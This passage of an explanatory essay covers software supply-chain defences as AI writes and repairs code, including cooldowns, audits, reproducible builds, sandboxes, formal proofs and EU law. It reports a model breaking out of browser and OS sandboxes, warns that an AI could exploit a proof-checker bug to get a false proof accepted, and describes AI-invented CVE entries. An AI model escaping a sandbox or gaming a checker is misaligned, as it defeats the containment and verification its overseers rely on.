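The quickest way to stop a bad version from spreading is to withdraw it from the registry, and registries offer several ways to do this. On npm, a maintainer can *deprecate* a version, which leaves it available but prints a warning when someone installs it. On PyPI, a maintainer can *yank* a version, and installers then skip it unless a project requires that exact version. A registry can also delete a version, as npm does with malware.

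Deleting a package can break the projects that depend on it. In 2016, builds failed at thousands of projects after the author of left-pad, an 11-line npm package, removed it. Most of the projects' developers hadn't known they depended on it. npm has since limited what authors can delete, but packages still disappear fairly often. Robinson and colleagues drew 1.5 million package names from a 2023 list and dropped about 400,000 because the package was no longer available or only a stub remained. They don't report how many were dropped for each reason.

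None of these measures changes a copy that somebody has already installed. If the camera library's maintainer withdraws 2.4.0, new installations will get another version, but the couriers' counters will go on crashing. The version may also remain in a company's private mirror of the registry, or in a system image it copies to each new server. Developers whose lockfile names the deleted version will learn of the withdrawal when the build fails at their next fresh installation, but someone who never reinstalls may never learn of it.

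People can download public packages without an account, so the registry has no list of users to contact when a package is faulty. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) describes a partial remedy in its *Case Study* (2026). It keeps data on malicious packages, which GitHub has added to its advisory database so that Dependabot can warn of malware in eight package ecosystems. Those warnings go to projects that list the package, so a programmer who installed it once on a laptop to try it out would not get one.

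Malware may also do its damage before anyone deletes it. In the Nx case, attackers kept using the stolen credentials for weeks after npm removed the malicious versions. A registry cannot replace a victim's passwords and keys, so victims had to replace every one on the affected machine themselves.

### AI-driven discovery in 2026

AI can read every line of a program with little effort, including lines no person has had reason to look at for years, so it could shorten the longest stage. Gamblin (2026) reports in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* that one of Anthropic's models found 22 flaws that Mozilla repaired in version 148 of its Firefox browser, and that a newer model found 271 old bugs repaired in version 150. Such discoveries may lengthen the measured lifetimes of flaws for a while, because the figures will now include old flaws that used to be missing.

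Microsoft and GitHub ran a pilot to test how such findings could become repairs. Microsoft's scanner, MDASH, uses more than 100 specialised AI agents to look for flaws, debate the candidates and try to prove that an attacker could exploit them. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a test driver, with no false alarms. Real projects needed much more human filtering. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) report that the pilot narrowed thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

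A Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), gives the results of a trial by Microsoft and GitHub. GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining flaws by hand and suggested repairs, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached a published release, so software that depended on these projects had no official release that repaired the other 85.

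The filtering saved the maintainers a great deal of work. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that reading and understanding an ordinary security report takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, 3,000 unfiltered findings would have taken at least 1,500 hours. A maintainer of Netty, a Java networking library, said that the bottleneck was now the maintainers' limited time for repairs, rather than finding flaws. So AI can reveal a flaw years sooner, but the flaw must still wait until a maintainer has time to deal with it.

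The public catalogues have also grown faster than expected. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, had forecast 43,757 new CVEs for 2026. Gamblin found that the January to April count was 46.3% above the forecast, a figure FIRST repeated in its mid-year update. He attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations that had expanded their cataloguing, partly by assigning numbers to flaws already known. He expected under 1% of the CVEs from those two organisations for the rest of the year to need immediate action, meaning that they had known attacks or a predicted chance of attack above 10%.

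APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises FIRST's update. It attributes more of the rise in CVEs to AI-assisted discovery than the update does, but agrees that the number of flaws attackers exploit had stayed roughly flat. It adds that projects were fixing more flaws in each release without releasing more often, so dependent projects might not have many more updates to install.

The spring figures are now out of date. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, cites 88,601 new CVEs by 29 October, already about twice the forecast for the whole year. Epoch AI's figures for June and July also show a sharp rise in severe flaws, which makes it less clear that the growth is mostly harmless. Either way, a person who receives a hundred alerts is more likely to miss the one that is urgent, and a larger catalogue can make recall less reliable even when every entry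 is correct.

Some CVE entries describe flaws that don't exist. The security firm JFrog checked 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*. They included supposed critical flaws in SQLite, a database program built into many applications. The fake entries reached the US government's database, and one had the maximum severity score of 10. Constantin warns that AI agents that repair bugs are especially likely to treat such entries as real. An agent trying to repair an imaginary flaw may change working code, and a hurried maintainer might merge the change because it appears to fix a critical flaw.

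Genuine-looking reports can be wrong in less obvious ways. According to Alpha-Omega's guide, maintainers of Lodash, a popular JavaScript library, close about 95% of the reports they receive, and many of those include a working demonstration. The code does what the reporter says, but the maintainers don't consider it a flaw in Lodash. Someone who knows the project has to make that judgement. Human review therefore slows down genuine warnings, but GitHub declined to skip it during the surge because it also keeps false ones from spreading.

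### Repairs written by AI

AI now writes some of the repairs. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal and colleagues looked for signs of AI in the commits cited by GitHub's reviewed advisories. They found them for 1.0% of advisories published in 2025 and 4.1% of those published in the first nine months of 2026. From July to September 2026, the monthly share was between 6.4% and 9.9%. These figures exclude 29 advisories whose only sign of AI was a human co-author named Devin. Nearly all of the commits counted credited an AI directly, most often Claude. The count misses unlabelled AI work, and some of the cited commits may be tests or other related changes rather than the repair itself.

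Segal and colleagues found that, among advisories that projects published themselves, those with signs of AI waited a median of 7.4 days for GitHub's review, compared with 5.3 days for others from the same weeks. This wait begins after the project has published its advisory, so it can't show whether AI helped the maintainer write the fix sooner.

A maintainer still has to approve an AI-written repair, sometimes with less information than for an ordinary change. GitHub lets maintainers prepare security fixes in a temporary private copy of the project, but Alpha-Omega warns that automated tests do not run there, so maintainers must do those checks themselves. When they merge the fix, GitHub squashes each pull request into a single commit, so an AI's name can be lost. Publishing the advisory then deletes the private copy and all its review comments. Outsiders may therefore find it harder than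 usual to see who wrote the repair and how carefully anyone checked it.

Repairs can be incomplete or introduce new faults. Chardet's UTF-7 fault came back twice after its first fix, and the Nx team's first attempt to remove its flawed workflow left copies on other branches. If 2% of repairs contain a new fault, the 55 repairs in the Microsoft and GitHub pilot would add about one. That fault would spread in a release whose version number signals that dependent projects should update promptly.

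Automatic updating delivers both repairs and new faults sooner. A project that installs each release within ten days instead of 110 is exposed to a repaired flaw for 100 fewer days, but it also receives any new fault 100 days earlier, when fewer people have had time to find it. A project that installs each release within the hour gets every repair almost at once, but it would have installed the malicious versions of Nx just as quickly.

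## Checks that can be added after the merge

People can add several protections after the merge, often without the publisher's help. One is to wait before adopting a new release. A project that waited a day each time would have avoided the malicious versions of Nx.

### Waiting periods

A *waiting period*, which programmers usually call a cooldown, is a setting that makes a tool ignore any version younger than a chosen age. If the parcel-measuring firm sets it to seven days, its tools will not install version 2.4.0 of the camera library until a week after release. According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), the update bot Renovate introduced a waiting period in 2019 because npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. The tools that added waiting periods in 2025 and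 2026 did so to guard against malicious releases.

Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, tracks which tools support them:

| Tool | Used for | Support for waiting periods |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | JavaScript | Since September 2025 |
| npm | JavaScript | Since February 2026 |
| pip | Python | Since January 2026, at first only with a fixed cut-off date |
| Bundler | Ruby | Since June 2026 |
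| Cargo | Rust | Only in test versions, since August 2026 |
| Go's own tools | Go | Under discussion |
| Maven and Gradle | Java | No discussion found |
| Dependabot | Update bot | Since July 2025, now three days by default |
| Snyk | Update bot | 21 days, which users cannot change |

Defaults matter most because many projects never change their settings. Since version 11, pnpm has by default waited until a release is one day old before installing it, according to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*.

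The best-known evidence is engineer William Woodruff's review of ten attacks that spread through packages. Eight lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have protected most users. A much shorter wait is often enough. Datadog Security Labs found that waiting one day would have blocked the malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library. But Woodruff, who advocates waiting, chose a small sample, and no sample can include undiscovered attacks. The xz backdoor was public for about five weeks before Freund found it.

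Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting works only because other people install the new version first and get hacked. In the earlier example, 10,000 users reported a fault about once every ten days, so the chance of at least one report in the first week is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%. If 9,000 users wait a week, the other 1,000 have only a 7% chance of reporting the fault in that time. If all 10,000 wait, the chance is zero and everyone gets the fault a week later.

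Defenders of waiting reply that security companies' scanners examine new packages whether or not anyone has installed them. Paterson agrees that these scanners are improving and would benefit from more time. The reply is fairly convincing for malicious code, although a user, not a scanner, raised the alarm about Nx. It is much weaker for ordinary mistakes, which make up most AI-written faults. A scanner that looks for stolen passwords isn't designed to flag an undefined name in a camera library.

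Paterson proposes that the registry hold every release for a few days before anyone can install it. This would also protect a programmer who installs a package by hand on a laptop with no waiting period set. The registry could notify a package's maintainers of each queued release, so they could stop any they had not made. Debian already works somewhat like this. A new version normally spends two to ten days in its "unstable" collection before it moves to "testing".

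Waiting also delays fixes. Dependabot's security updates skip the waiting period for this reason, but they depend on a reviewed advisory, and by September 2026 GitHub often took six weeks to review one. Until then, the waiting period applies to a fix as it does to any other release. The few extra days could matter a great deal if attackers are already using the flaw, but otherwise they add little to the months that projects typically take to update.

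A waiting period takes almost no work to set up and gives people and scanners time to check a new version, but it doesn't require them to. If neither does, the version goes in when the period ends.

### Shared audits

A project can instead refuse a new version until someone has read it. Mozilla's cargo-vet does this for Rust programs. It compares a project's dependencies with a file of *audits*, in which people record that they have read a particular version and judged it against stated criteria. The check fails if a dependency has no suitable audit. One built-in criterion is that the package is safe to run on a developer's machine. A stricter one is that it is safe to deploy, which roughly means it won't bring a serious security hole into a live product.

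Few teams could read all the code they depend on, so cargo-vet reduces how much they have to review. A team can exempt the versions it already uses and start with new ones. An auditor who trusts version 2.3.1 needs to read only the differences between it and 2.4.0. Teams can also import audits from organisations they trust, such as Mozilla or Google, so many projects can use one person's audit.

Of the checks that users can add, this one comes closest to a second merge decision, because someone who had no part in publishing the code reads it before it goes in. It is good at catching malicious code and glaring security holes. An ordinary bug could pass, since the built-in criteria cover safety and not whether the package does its job. When users import an audit instead of doing their own, they also go back to relying on a single shared check.

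The main difficulty with auditing is that it takes skilled readers' time, and AI increases the amount they have to read. An auditor of chardet would have had to review seven releases in about five weeks in early 2026, including the complete rewrite. A team might reasonably hand such work to an AI, but the audit file would then, like the approvals at Bashi AI, name a person without showing whether that person had read anything.

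### Reproducible builds and component inventories

An auditor who reads the source code also needs to know that the package was built from it. With a *reproducible build*, anyone who uses the same source and tools gets a package that is identical down to the last bit. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as recording the time or listing files in whatever order the computer returns them. Once developers remove these differences, independent computers can rebuild each release and compare the results, and any mismatch means that something other than the source and tools affected the package.

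Rebuilding a package from source and comparing the result with the published copy would expose a package that an attacker had built from altered code and uploaded with a stolen token, as happened to Nx. This check also goes further than a provenance attestation, which named the right repository for a malicious package in the TanStack attack. Rebuilding xz from its published archive would not have helped, because the archive already contained the extra instruction. Someone would have had to rebuild xz from the repository or compare the archive with the repository.

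A reproducible build cannot reveal a fault in the source. If an AI leaves a name undefined and a maintainer merges the change, every independent computer that builds the code will reproduce the mistake. Comparing the builds requires human judgement only when they don't match. For AI-written code, the comparison is useful because it confirms that users receive whatever the maintainer checked.

A *component inventory*, or software bill of materials, lists the packages and versions in a product in a form that programs can read. It helps people find affected products faster once someone has found a fault, but it doesn't catch faults either. If the measuring firm gave the courier an inventory of its software, the courier could search it for the camera library and learn within minutes that its counters had version 2.4.0. Tools can generate inventories automatically, so they take little work to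 produce.

An inventory may leave out copied code. It also doesn't show whether a product ever calls the faulty function in a package. A company that searches for a flawed package may therefore find hundreds of products that contain it, though only a few are in danger.

### Limits on what a program can do

Audits and scans work only if a person or tool detects the fault. A *run-time limit* specifies in advance which files, devices or connections a program may use, and the operating system blocks access to any others.

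Suppose the photo program from the earlier example can delete only files that it created. The AI still writes the faulty clean-up routine, the engineer still approves it, and the update still arrives overnight. But when the program tries to delete the owner's accounts, the operating system blocks the deletion. This limit reduces the harm without the engineer having to know about her folder or any reviewer having to notice the fault, because it applies to whatever the program tries to delete, regardless of the reason.

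The same approach can protect the couriers' invoices. If the firm sets its database to give each courier only its own records, couriers can't see each other's invoices even on a page that doesn't check who owns them. Limits are less useful when the harmful action looks the same as the intended one. The camera library has to report a parcel's size, for example, and permissions can't stop it from reporting the wrong size.

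Most limits also apply to a whole program, so its packages share all its permissions. If the measuring software is allowed to use the internet, a malicious version of its camera library can use it too, and send data to a stranger.

Limits can also apply during installation. npm users can turn off installation scripts, which malware like that in the Nx packages relies on. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* recommends this, but warns that it breaks some legitimate packages and doesn't stop malicious code that runs later. Limits typically require someone to work out what each program needs, and if they are too tight, the software stops working, which tempts people to switch them off.

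A person usually sets the limit once, and a machine then applies it to every action, including actions on files that did not exist when the person set it. Phones sometimes bring a person's decision closer to its effect by asking the owner before an app reads her location. This is a little like the oracle's arrangement, although people who see many such questions tend to agree without reading them.

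Attackers can sometimes break out of a *sandbox*, an enclosure that applies such limits to a program. Anthropic had Claude write attacks on flaws in Firefox, and the few that worked did so only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as the first to break through browser and operating system sandboxes consistently. Sandboxes remain useful against accidental faults, since a clean-up routine with a mistake isn't designed to escape.

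### Machine-checked proofs

Developers can rule out some faults by proving that a program has a certain property. They write the property in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof. This used to take far too much work for ordinary software. The proofs for seL4, an operating system core with about 10,000 lines of code, took around 20 person-years.

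AI has reduced the effort needed for formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification start-up, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

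The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into statements that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled test program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the checker Rocq verified them. Claude also found and patched bugs. In those cases the proof covers the patched code, so users benefit only after they receive the patch.

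Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs suit AI particularly well because the checker rejects any false step a model invents, and the model has to try again. He would prefer such a proof to a human review of AI-written code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts Claude's output for the project at a billion lines, which is too much for anyone to read, but a sound checker makes reading it unnecessary.

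The proofs do not establish whether the libraries give correct answers, and they cover only the parts of each library that the tests reach. They also assume that the program does one thing at a time, so they would not rule out a fault like the one that caused Microsoft's November outage, in which parts of a program blocked one another.

A proof about compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but it may not hold in practice if its description of the processor or of Linux is wrong. Anthropic and Theorem proved their results for a mathematical description of Linux on RISC-V processors, which are much less common than the x86 processors in most servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete run of a program on x86, which is harder to describe.

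Faults can also exist in the software that proven code depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. Mason (2026), under the same title, quotes results showing that 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application code and that both bugs found were outside what the proofs covered. These results are strong evidence that the proofs hold for the code they cover.

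The checker itself can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a version of Lean, another widely used checker, accepting a tiny, invalid proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The developers have fixed the bug. Such errors are rare, but an AI might find one if it searches hard for any proof the checker will accept.

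People still have to decide what to prove. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code library behind the Signal messaging app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that somebody has to trust. A reviewer therefore has far less to read, but a mistake in those 26,000 lines could make a valid proof worthless. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) think that writing good specifications is now the bottleneck. People make their decision about the specification instead of the code, and only a machine checks each new version of the code against it.

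### Two European laws

The European Union has passed two laws that hold companies responsible for components they did not write. Under both, a company's duties are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must take care that third-party components, including free open-source ones, do not make their products insecure. They must keep a component inventory that covers at least the direct dependencies, though they need not publish it. If they find a flaw in a component, they must report it to its maintainer and share any fix they have written. They must also handle flaws for a support period, normally at least five years.

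A separate duty to report attacks applies from 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice.

Volunteers who publish open-source software without making a business of it have none of these duties. The Act puts lighter duties on "stewards", organisations such as foundations that support open-source software meant for commercial use, and exempts them from fines. If the maintainer of the camera library works on it unpaid, the legal duties belong to the measuring firm that sells a product containing it. The firm therefore has a reason to check the library or help pay for someone else to check it. But the Act does not require that a person read a component's code, and a firm might meet much of its duty of care with automated tests and searches of flaw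 databases.

The new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A person who suffers harm has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence.

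If an update to a new photo program deletes the owner's household accounts, she may therefore have a claim against the company, even though an AI wrote the routine and an engineer reviewed it carefully. The company cannot avoid liability by arguing that the program was sound when she got it, because the company controlled the update. If the accounts belonged to her business, the directive would not cover the loss, because it excludes data used for professional purposes. The courier could not claim under the directive either, because only natural persons can. The customer who could not get a price would also have no claim under it, because he suffered no injury or damage to his property or data.

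Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt here too, but a manufacturer that builds it into a product can be liable for its defects. Both laws give companies that sell software a financial reason to add checks before a faulty update arrives, and they determine who pays afterward, but neither stops the update itself.

### What two further checks add

Extra checks help more when they don't all miss the same faults. Suppose a maintainer reviews 1,000 faulty changes and misses 30% of them, as in the earlier example. The project then adds two more checks, perhaps an AI reviewer and an outside audit, each of which would miss 30% on its own. If the three checks miss faults independently, 2.7% of the faulty changes (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all of them, so 27 get through instead of 300.

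Now suppose that a share b of all faults is invisible to every check, for instance because they appear only with a customer's old camera. For the remaining faults, the checks fail independently with probability r. If each check still misses a share m overall, then m = b + (1 − b)r, which gives

r = (m − b) / (1 − b).

The share of faults that gets past k checks is

b + (1 − b)r^k.

With m at 30%, the number of faults that get through changes as follows:

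| Faults invisible to every check | After the maintainer | After two checks | After three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 90 | 27 |
| 5% | 300 | 116 | 67 |
| 10% | 300 | 144 | 110 |
| 20% | 300 | 213 | 202 |
| 30% | 300 | 300 | 300 |

In the last row, the further checks remove no more faults because they miss exactly the ones that the maintainer misses. When 20% of faults are invisible, the second check still removes 87 faults, but the third removes only 11, and no number of similar checks could bring the number of remaining faults below 200.

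A different kind of protection can prevent more harm than another reviewer, even if it is less reliable. Suppose the project in the 20% row uses a run-time limit as its third check, and the limit prevents the harm from half of all faults, whether or not a reviewer could have seen them. About 106 of the 1,000 faults could still do harm, compared with 202 with a third reviewer who catches 70% of faults but has the same blind spots as the first two.
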